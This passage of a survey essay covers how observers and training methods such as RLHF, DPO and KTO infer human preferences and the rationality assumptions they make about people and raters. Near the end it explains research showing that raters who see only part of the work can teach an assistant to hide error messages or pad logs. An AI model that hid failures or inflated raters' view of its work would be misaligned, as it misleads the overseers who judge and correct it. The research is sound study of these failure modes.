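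Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They asked several models to predict choices on 9,831 of the choices13k problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the same rule. Asking GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose brought its predictions closer to the human choices.

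The same models interpreted choices much as people do. In a second test, they inferred which objects a person likes from her choice among several sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. People also tend to treat others as more rational than they are, so a language model's account of someone's motives can seem perceptive to a person who makes the same mistake.

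Most of the evidence on newer models is about their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average than a sure amount, and 3 per cent of the time when it was worth less. The figures were 97 and 6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and 83 and 54 per cent for the older GPT-4o mini. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) estimates β separately for gains and losses, and finds that people's choices are moderately consistent for gains but close to random for losses. On the other features it measured, such as attitude to risk, people resembled most language models. GPT-4o's own choices were about as rational as its predictions of people's choices, but a newer model could choose by average value and still correctly predict that people don't.

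Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) come closer to testing this in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*. They had eight recent language models stand in for people in a spending survey, several economic games and a hiring experiment. In the survey, most of the models fitted the spread of human answers worse than a uniform guess, because their answers were too alike. Decision models, a newer kind of system that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, matched the human spread better in all three settings. So the problem is at least partly specific to models that write text.

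In the hiring experiment, which Mas and Pallais had run with real applicants to a call centre, people chose between a standard office job and one with different hours or a different place of work. As the pay gap changed, the applicants moved gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly. The gradual change could come from differences in taste or from mistakes. Because some applicants took the less flexible job even when it paid $5 less, Mas and Pallais estimated that 25 to 30 per cent were choosing at random. They removed this share and treated the remaining variation as taste. Most of the applicants who gave up $5 for the less flexible job probably weren't paying attention, but someone who wanted fixed hours badly enough would have made the same choice.

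## Using evidence other than choices

An employer who wants to know whether an applicant gave up $5 to get fixed hours, or just wasn't paying attention, could ask her or people who know her. With better instruments than anyone has today, he could also look at what happened in her brain. Any of this evidence can favour one decomposition over another that fits her choices equally well, but only if he assumes something about how the evidence relates to her goals.

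Stuart Armstrong explains in a post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, that such an assumption changes the relative odds of two decompositions that fit the same behaviour. The observer can build the assumption into his starting probabilities or apply it as an extra adjustment when the relevant evidence turns up. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, though one may be much easier to compute.

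### Felt regret

Suppose the salad-eater says every morning that she should not have eaten the cake, and every afternoon that she is glad she had the salad. The observer can infer that she prefers salad at both meals if he or she assumes that people's expressions of regret and satisfaction are true. Of the four earlier readings, only "weak at night" is consistent with this preference.

Armstrong's own example is a person who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Let $\alpha$ be how much more she values the sword. She may also care about what she says, so let $g$ be what she gains by saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after getting the sword, and $d$ what she gains by saying it after getting the phone. Her words then imply

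$$g \ge 0 \ge d \quad \text{if she is rational,}$$
$$g \le 0 \le d \quad \text{if she always does the worst thing.}$$

Neither line contains $\alpha$. She didn't choose the gift, so her behaviour places no limit on how much she likes it. The assumption that felt regret is accurate adds the constraint $\alpha \ge 0$, which means she wants the sword at least as much as the phone.

This still leaves a perverse interpretation, in which she wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails at lying every time. Armstrong lets her act to improve her chances of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and says she wants it, she is at least sensible about gifts. She could still be perverse about speech, but that explanation requires a separate planner for talking, and it becomes more complicated as the observer varies the experiment. Simplicity alone could not distinguish goals from their opposites,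 but it becomes useful once the regret she feels has established which gift she wants.

But felt regret is often a poor guide. She may praise the phone because her grandmother gave it to her, or complain about cake because everyone in her office is on a diet. Armstrong accepts that the assumption holds only in some contexts, which would be complicated to describe. An observer who allows complicated exceptions again risks confusing values with noise and biases. One reader of the post imagines a person who regrets every choice she makes, so her regret is no evidence of her preferences. Armstrong also warns that relying on felt regret alone could produce a machine that merely minimises it. Such a machine might talk people out of their disappointment without giving them anything they wanted.

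Hindsight causes a different problem. Someone who skips travel insurance and breaks a leg will wish she had bought it. Her regret is good evidence that she dislikes large hospital bills, but not that skipping the insurance was a mistake given what she knew. In a sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong separates regret about an outcome from regret about a decision, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?" Regret about decisions leads people to see themselves as partly irrational. But hindsight can distort this regret too, because someone who knows how things turned out may feel that she should have known all along.

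An observer could ask her whether her regret was genuine, or train a program on examples that people have labelled as lies. Armstrong's sequel points out that both methods still depend on people's judgments. If she might mislead him about the cake, she might also mislead him about whether she was misleading him. If other people label the examples, the observer is using their biased judgments to correct for her biases.

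Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person's goals and beliefs are the same in both cases, so any difference should come from bias. People also seem to discount the future less when they state preferences than when they act. Comparing the two could reduce the number of assumptions an observer needs, though Martin expects the observer would still need some explicit labels. If someone approves of eating salad but eats cake, either her approval or her choice could be biased. She may approve of salad because it sounds virtuous.

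### Are statements just more behaviour?

People say that they want things, and that if they were more rational they would exercise instead of watching television. These statements seem to contradict a decomposition in which the speaker wants nothing, or in which she always does exactly what she wants. Some readers of Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think that such statements make a normative assumption unnecessary.

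Armstrong replies that a remark is one more action the observer has to interpret. If the speaker wants nothing and follows a script, the script includes the remark. If she wants to do whatever she does, she wants to make the remark, whether or not it is true. Armstrong compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. The same applies to everything anyone has ever said or written, because a perfectly rational population could have produced all of it for other purposes.

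This reply is correct, because Christiano's table of behaviour already contained the person's answers to every question. But the observer needs only a weak assumption. If he accepts that people usually mean what they say, he can discard the interpretation that she wants nothing. It is harder to decide when she doesn't mean what she says.

### Shared judgement

Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, including people who have never discussed it. In the sequel on *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong argues that this is because we call a change in behaviour irrational when we think its cause shouldn't matter. Preferring cereal in the morning and curry at lunch isn't irrational, because the time of day matters to what people want to eat. Most of our idea of rationality therefore consists of logic and a theory of what is irrelevant.

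To show this, Armstrong imagines three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, which is the usual one, people offer more for a product after hearing a high number. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them, and they offer more after a compliment. The third is the same as the second, except that the whole world is watching. The effect on the price could be identical in all three, but Armstrong would call it a bias in the first, perfectly rational in the third, and something in between in the second.

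Armstrong traces these verdicts to narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and others. In these stories, people have a few rich emotions, such as pride and shame, rather than many small, unconnected preferences. A liking for prices near a random number fits no such story, so we treat it as a quirk. A reader of the post makes the same point about people who lose money by making circular choices. They could be rational if they enjoyed the choosing, just as people pay repeatedly for other pleasures. To call them irrational, we need to know what people care about.

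*Humans interpreting humans* explicitly assumes that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about both. Most people will agree that a man who turns red, shouts and punches someone is probably angry with that person, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using similar mental machinery to judge one another, and largely the same machinery to judge themselves, so their opinions of other people tend to match those people's opinions of themselves.

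The explanation is plausible, but similar machinery will also produce similar errors. Participants in Stanley and colleagues' research, for example, made the same mistake when predicting what would bother one another. Agreement also varies, as the differences between Americans and Indians and the effects of question order show. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and they note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently. Asking people to point out one another's mistakes would not have revealed a bias that nobody had noticed. The assumption allows for this because it treats judgements as informative, not as correct, but it leaves open how much weight they deserve.

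Researchers often rely on shared judgement without saying so. *Humans interpreting humans* gives the example of assuming that a person is almost perfectly rational when she has few options but not when she has many. Armstrong thinks this is fine as long as researchers realise they are projecting their own idea of a sensible person onto the subject, not discovering the correct setting as they might when tuning an image-recognition program.

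A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that learning how people judge one another's goals is no easier than learning the goals themselves. Suppose Ann believes that Ben wants money, but with more time and information would conclude that he wants leisure. An observer who copies Ann's present belief would be wrong about what Ben wants. To correct the error, the observer must know how Ann's judgement fails, which is the original problem again. Armstrong agrees that it is no easier, but he thinks both problems can be solved and sees an advantage in learning how people judge goals, because that method would apply to everyone, while knowing Ben's goals helps little in understanding anyone else.

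### A hand of poker

Researchers can also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house of three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob might hold, only the pair of remaining tens would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can call and compare hands, or fold and let him win.

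She calls, perhaps because she wants money, trusts the odds and expects to win. Or she may want Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and hope that a big win will put him in a good mood. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

Now suppose that Alice is a program whose code we can read. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* gives a version that calculates

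$$P = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_2.$$

Here $h_1$ is her chance of winning judged from the cards, $h_2$ is her chance judged from Bob's manner, and $a$ sets how much she relies on the cards. Suppose $h_1$ is 0.999 and $h_2$ is 0.2. One line of the code then compares $P$ with 0.5.

| | Relies on the cards, $a = 1$ | Relies on Bob's manner, $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Calls if $P$ is above 0.5 | Calls, expecting to win | Folds, to save money |
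| Calls if $P$ is below 0.5 | Folds, to let Bob win | Calls, expecting to lose |

The programs at the top left and bottom right both call, so someone who sees only the call can't tell them apart. Reading the code distinguishes them, because one contains "above" and the other "below".

We could watch Alice for longer to see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. According to *Figuring out what Alice wants*, this would work for a human Alice, but only because we already assume so much about people. An Alice who wants Bob could still behave in every situation just like someone who wants money. Such an agent is possible, though she would not be recognisably human.

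### What the variables mean

Reading the code helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest. We called $h_2$ Alice's chance of winning because it falls when Bob looks confident. But Alice may think that Bob looks confident when his cards are bad. The calculation would be the same, but a low $h_2$ would then mean that she expects to win, and the program at the top right would describe her folding to please Bob.

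Armstrong thinks that a variable's connections can settle its meaning. If $h_2$ falls after Bob turns out to have had a good hand, and rises after he turns out to have had a bad one, it is probably an estimate of Alice's chances. The case is stronger if $h_2$ also rises when her own cards are better. A variable can represent something even if it does so badly. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" for "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York" because her model of his associations is wrong and gets worse with experience. If that model belongs to a larger part of her program that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing, although the model alone might look like an attempt to lose.

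Researchers can already study language models in this way, because they can record everything that happens inside them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 200 runs in which the model gpt-oss-20b made 3,194 decisions while moving around a grid. The researchers wanted to know whether its bad moves came from false beliefs about the grid, from unsuitable preferences, or from failing to act on good ones. They trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the state of the grid before and after the model reasoned about a move. They knew the true state at every step, so they could check what the activity represented. They had no such check for the model's preferences, which they estimated with inverse reinforcement learning. As a control, they applied the same method to a perfect planner's moves, which revealed the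 best actions for the task much more clearly than the model's moves did.

Brain scans could provide similar evidence about people, since they partly show how the brain handles particular concepts and images. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong says that neuroscience could establish whether people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias, but concedes that this is close to science fiction for now. The commenter who doubted that judgements are easier to learn than goals predicts that most neuroscientists would not expect such methods to work within ten years. Even with better scanners, the observer would have to interpret what he sees. When Ann thinks about Ben, her brain models his wishes, and the observer has to avoid mistaking them for hers. He also has to decide whether her reflexes express anything she values.

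### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong's plan for working out what a person wants combines these kinds of evidence. *Ultra-simplified research agenda* starts from the claim that a machine needs a human theory of mind, our largely unconscious ability to attribute beliefs and desires to one another. Armstrong looks for this ability in the way people privately rate actions and events. When someone imagines a dark alley and thinks that going down it would be worse than walking round, that comparison is a small piece of preference. People also have preferences about their preferences, so *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the next step as sorting these pieces by level and combining them from the top down. The result is a single utility function over possible histories of the world.

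For the salad-eater, the pieces would include her pleasure in cake, her resolution at noon and perhaps a wish to be someone who keeps resolutions. Armstrong is reluctant to discard any of them, and would rather give a craving she disowns a very low weight than ignore it. A helper then doesn't have to label the craving as simply a goal or a mistake, but what it serves for dinner now depends on the weights. Armstrong admits that any way of resolving such conflicts will be contentious, and wants an explicit method so that others can criticise it.

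### Language models as judges of other people's goals

A commenter on the short version of the agenda doubted that anyone needs to deliberately build a theory of mind into a machine. The commenter argued that people can't explain how they recognise cats either, yet programs that learn from pictures do better than programs with handwritten rules. Armstrong agreed that the same methods might learn theory of mind from suitable data, but said they would not settle questions that people's preferences leave open.

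Human writing is full of remarks about what people want and where they go wrong. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how a program might learn from this writing. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach the program roughly what a preference is, and it can then interpret novels and psychology papers. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The program would already need to understand preferences to learn about them from the text, and it would make large errors wherever it had no labels.

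Language models have made the optimistic scenario look more likely, at least for ordinary cases. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer people's tastes from simple choices, its answers almost matched those of human judges. Harder tests have given mixed results. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used 78 scenes in which a student walks across a campus to a food truck without being able to see all the trucks. It compared models' answers with people's average judgements of what the student believed and wanted.

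| Who makes the inference | Correlation on beliefs | Correlation on desires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gemini, from its own formal description of the scene | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| A Bayesian program, from Gemini's description | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Gemini could describe the scene well enough for the Bayesian program to use, but could not draw the conclusions itself. The stronger o3 did about as well as the combined system in most versions of a different task, in which gems were behind locked doors. When the instructions said that one key could open several doors, o3's correlation with people's answers fell to 0.52, against 0.75 for the combined system. Newer models may well do better, but the best results here relied on the researchers building the assumption of Boltzmann rationality into the Bayesian program. The tests also didn't include people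 who planned badly.

*AutoToM* (2025) also has a language model estimate how likely an action is, given someone's goal and beliefs. It instructs the model to treat any action that doesn't fit the person's beliefs as very unlikely, unless she is trying to hinder someone. Here too the model applies a rationality assumption supplied by the designers.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well the model GPT-OSS infers goals from lists of actions. The lists could leave out intermediate steps, though the prompt didn't mention this, so some actions looked like mistakes because they seemed to break the rules. The model ignored these apparent violations in one problem, but in another it concluded that it could not infer the goal and gave every candidate the same score. A careful observer would have considered whether a step was missing or the person had made a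 mistake, as Alanqary and colleagues' participants often did when they inferred a goal from a failed plan.

Asking questions can make up for some of this weakness. In simulations for *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot had to work out a person's goal without a list of possibilities. Small language models ranked the right goal first 56 per cent of the time, and an earlier method that added Bayesian reasoning did so 57 per cent of the time. A new system that could also ask questions reached 75 per cent with a small model and 79 per cent with a large one. Real people would probably give less useful answers, because they may hide what they want to spare someone's feelings.

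So language models can supply much of the shared judgement that Armstrong wanted to extract, including the tendency to treat people as more rational than they are, which Liu and colleagues found. If a model's output matches human judges' view that someone made a mistake, that isn't independent confirmation, because the model learned from what people like them wrote. Where people disagree, it has learned from both sides. Some writers treat cake at night as a lapse and others as a pleasure, and although a model can generate arguments for either view, the helper still has to decide which to act on.

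## What training on human ratings assumes about the raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows raters two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and trains a language model to give answers like the ones they choose. RLHF is probably the most widely used form of goal inference, and like the others it needs a rationality model.

### From ratings to rewards

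RLHF uses the Boltzmann formula for two options, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is worth $r(x,y)$ to a rater, she prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The rationality parameter β is missing because developers usually set it to 1.

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The developer adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

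$$-\sum \ln \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer a rater chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. If the network scores both answers equally, her choice has a probability of one half, and training pushes the scores apart. Once the chosen answer is ahead by 3, her choice has a probability of 95 per cent, and training pushes only a tenth as hard.

The developer then trains the language model, $\pi$, to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage:

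$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\tau$ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. Many papers write $\tau$ as β, but it is a training setting and does not measure how rational the raters are.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that does without the reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy for the objective above has a known form, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

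$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \quad\text{so}\quad r(x,y) = \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau \ln Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the rater's choice in terms of the language model itself:

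$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\tau \ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The developer trains the model to make this probability high. DPO removes a step from the computation but makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

### When raters favour longer answers

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 70 per cent of the time. The true gap in reward is zero, but the gap that best fits their choices at β = 1 is

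$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

More ratings make this estimate more precise, but they don't correct its systematic bias. Its standard error falls from about 0.22 after 100 ratings to about 0.02 after 10,000, yet the estimate still converges to 0.85.

The extra 0.85 can lead raters to prefer the longer answer even when the shorter one is better. If the shorter answer is really better by 0.5, the longer one still comes out 0.35 ahead, and raters choose it 59 per cent of the time.

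Training can then exaggerate the preference. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of giving the longer answer by $e^{0.85/\tau}$. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and $\tau$ is 1, the trained model gives the longer one 70 per cent of the time, as often as the raters chose it. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the odds of the longer answer are about 4,800 to 1.

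In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found a similar preference among real raters in MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people judged more than 10,000 pairs of answers. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, raters chose it about 73 per cent of the time. DPO training on these ratings lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words), and a larger model's from 310 to 378.

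These answers were not equally good, so raters may have been right to prefer some of the longer ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since people often want more detail and sometimes ask for it.

The ratings cannot answer this question. Suppose rater $k$ adds $\theta_k$ to the value of any long answer. She then prefers a long answer to a short one with probability

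$$\sigma(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} + \theta_k).$$

If we add 1 to the reward of every long answer and subtract 1 from every rater's bias towards length, $\theta_k$, the probability of each choice stays the same. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, with enough overlap between the pairs people judge, we can infer from ratings how much the raters' biases differ, but not their average bias. If Ann picks the longer of two answers 80 per cent of the time and Ben picks it 60 per cent, her $\theta$ is 0.98 higher than his. Ben may be unbiased and the longer answer better by 0.41, or both may overrate length. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between such readings normative, and it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

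Their own method estimates the raters' bias during training and by default keeps the model about as likely to show the attribute as it was before training. It removed about half of the length that DPO had added. They also tested it on a bias they created by adding signatures to answers and simulating raters who favoured some names. DPO raised the share of answers that the models signed with women's names from about half to 96 or 97 per cent, and the new method removed about nine tenths of that increase. They knew that the names in this test had nothing to do with quality, but nobody knows whether the same is true of length. The method also corrects only the attributes that someone specifies.

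Correcting for length can go too far. An older method that penalises long answers removed more of the added length, but it reversed the bias by Ferrara and colleagues' measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics questions, while some of the best current models penalise them.

Raters have other tastes that training can pick up. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters reward answers that flatter or agree with them, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour conventional wording even between equally correct answers. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people called a comparison a tie and the AI judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time.

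### Judging results or judging decisions

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters compare two values, but when a system acts over many steps it isn't obvious which values they compare. Most researchers have assumed that a rater who watches two clips of a system at work adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that she instead judges how far each clip falls short of the best behaviour. For clips $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the two accounts are

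$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{\xi_1} r - \sum_{\xi_2} r\Bigr),$$
$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\bigl(\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1)\bigr), \qquad \text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected reward the system can get from state $s_t$ onwards, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the highest it can get if it first takes action $a_t$ there.

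One of their examples compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, a crash is already likely, but the driver escapes with a scrape. If a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash −100, the rewards in the first clip add up to 0 and those in the second to −1, so the first account predicts that raters will prefer the first clip, where the car is about to crash. The regret is 100 in the first clip, because the driver started out safe and is now about to crash, and 0 in the second, because a scrape was the best outcome still possible.

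Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret only when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state.

The sum of rewards offers no such guarantee. Suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so the ratings stay the same. But the robot now gets a reward of 1 for each step, so the best policy is to never reach the goal.

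The sum can also fail when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize, which is either 9 or 11. A rater who judges by results ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whichever the prize is. Her ratings are the same in both cases, although the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. A rater who judges by regret prefers gambling to playing safe when the prize is 11, even if the system then loses.

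To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery van earns money for reaching its destination and loses it for hitting a sheep. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the rules. The regret account typically gave a probability of 57 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 54 per cent for the sum account and 50 per cent for guessing. Reward functions learned with the regret account also led to near-best driving more often when there were few ratings, though both accounts did well with many.

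The advantage is small. Raters can judge by regret only if they can recognise good behaviour, which is harder in an unfamiliar field than in this game. When a rater compares two single answers from a language model, the two accounts usually agree, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. The accounts can differ when a rater judges one turn of a longer conversation. For instance, a clarifying question doesn't help the user immediately but may lead to a better answer later.

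### Raters who see only part of the work

Both accounts assume that raters know what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of it, such as a log of a program's actions. A rater who sees log $o$ forms beliefs about what happened and judges by the total reward, $G$, that she expects given those beliefs:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o_1] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o_2])\bigr).$$

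In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, and that skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped it or hid a failure, so she values the log at the average, −3. At β = 1 she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88 per cent of the time, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

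Conversely, if a successful installation normally prints nothing and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped it, the assistant can learn to print long logs that she would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on human ratings can go wrong in only two ways, provided that the same events always produce the same log. If training favours a policy that isn't truly the best, then compared with the best policy, that policy makes raters overestimate its work more, sacrifices real value to stop them underestimating it, or does both. The same holds for DPO.

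A developer who knows what the rater saw and believed can correct for some of this. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings still fitted several reward functions. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden any errors, so the ratings show only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that strongly favours hiding errors can produce the same average as one that penalises it.

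### Prospect theory as a training objective

*KTO* (2024) replaces comparisons with verdicts on single answers, which raters mark as good or bad. It borrows from prospect theory the idea that people value an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Let $\rho = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for an answer, and let $z$ be the average of $\rho$ over the answers the model now gives. Training maximises

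$$\lambda_{\text{good}}\,\sigma\bigl(\kappa(\rho - z)\bigr) \ \text{for good answers}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{bad}}\,\sigma\bigl(\kappa(z - \rho)\bigr) \ \text{for bad ones},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Making a good answer more probable therefore brings less and less benefit, and a developer can imitate loss aversion by making $\lambda_{\text{bad}}$ larger than $\lambda_{\text{good}}$.

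*KTO* reports experiments in which the method did as well as or better than training on comparisons, and suggests that such objectives work partly because they reflect human biases. But better performance isn't evidence that raters value answers in this way. The method also doesn't correct the raters' biases. It trains the model to give answers that people with those biases would value, so a developer who thinks loss aversion is a mistake would not want it in the objective.

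### A different β for each comparison

In the method of Horter and colleagues, which gives less weight to choices that seem biased, β depends on $D$, the probability of bias that a language model acting as judge assigns to the chosen answer:

$$\beta = \sigma\bigl(k(c - D)\bigr).$$

In the main experiment, $c$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so a comparison with $D = 0.2$ gets a β of 0.998 and one with $D = 0.6$ gets 0.002. With these values of $D$, three biased choices together have less than a hundredth of the influence of one correct choice on an untrained reward model. This is why the method worked even when biased ratings outnumbered correct ones by three to one.

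The judge assesses both the question and the answer that the rater chose. Many people who are told about a politically active woman named Linda say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps full weight. When Horter and colleagues set β by the question alone, accuracy on a small set of questions fell from 54.6 to 9.4 per cent, no better than with a fixed β.

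The method also helped at other levels of bias. With equal numbers of biased and correct ratings, accuracy on the larger dataset was 82.7 per cent with the method and 47.9 per cent with a fixed β. With five biased ratings to every correct one, the figures were 53.5 and 1.8 per cent. A second language model improved from 45.8 per cent before training to 60.0 per cent after.

These results depend on knowing the right answers. On the larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the judge scored backwards, and reversed its scores for those. They also chose $k$ and $c$ by how well these values separated correct choices from biased ones. Nobody has such labels for most of what raters judge, so the judge would have to determine without them whether a preference for long answers is a bias. Real raters' errors may also be harder to recognise than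 textbook examples.

### Differences that raters miss

A rater can also choose badly because the difference between two answers is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds on rational inattention, the theory that people gather only as much information as seems worth the effort. In the model, the log odds that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j).$$

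Here $v_i$ is what she would think answer $i$ was worth after considering everything relevant, $\beta_{ij}$ is how much of the difference she notices, and $\eta_{ij}$ covers influences such as the order of the answers. Raters may split evenly because two answers are equally good or because they overlook a serious error in one of them, and a reward model treats the two cases alike.

If $\beta_{ij}$ is the same for every pair and $\eta_{ij}$ is zero, limited attention only shrinks the inferred rewards. If $\beta_{ij}$ varies between pairs, it can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B but not next to A. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison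 gives A a score of about 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. B comes first because its wide margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

No set of scores could fit these choices exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C, but here the sum is 2.4 and the log odds of A over C are 0.4. Xing proves that scores exist only if such sums agree around every loop of comparisons. Ratings can pass this test and still produce the wrong scores, for example when raters consistently favour some format. Without limits on $\eta_{ij}$, any values can fit the ratings.

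Even in the favourable case where $\eta_{ij}$ is zero and the developer knows $\beta_{ij}$, low attention increases the number of ratings needed. Suppose two answers differ by one unit, and the developer wants to identify the better one with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's bound, the developer needs at least 4 ratings if $\beta_{ij}$ is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If raters don't notice the difference at all, no number of ratings is enough.

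Xing looked for inconsistent loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing left out ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). But a single score per model still fitted the votes well, and counting ties as half a win weakened the result to p = 0.06. Xing also points out that combining votes from different people and prompts can create loops without any lapse of attention, so the votes are consistent with the theory but don't show that attention is the cause.

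Response times might help to separate close calls from differences that raters missed. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Nobody has shown that timing works as well for raters reading long answers, who may decide quickly because they have missed something.

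### Ratings without a preference behind them

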